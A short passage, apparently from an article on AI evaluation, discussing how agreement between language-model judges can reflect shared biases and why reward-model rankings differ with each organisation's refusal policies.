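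In another experiment, language models judged whether summaries were supported by their source articles. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 agreed with each other 89% of the time, compared with 73% for human raters, but neither matched an older metric trained for this task. Two judges may therefore agree because they share the same tendencies, and a high consistency score doesn't show that they are right.

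Gehrmann cites PPE's result on low quantiles as a reason to design leaderboards to reveal weaknesses instead of averaging results. The statistical evidence for that result is thin. A separate argument against a universal ranking is that reward models also encode an organisation's own policies, such as which requests a model should refuse. Two organisations with different policies could reasonably give opposite labels to the same pair of answers, so no choice of weights would produce a ranking that suits both.
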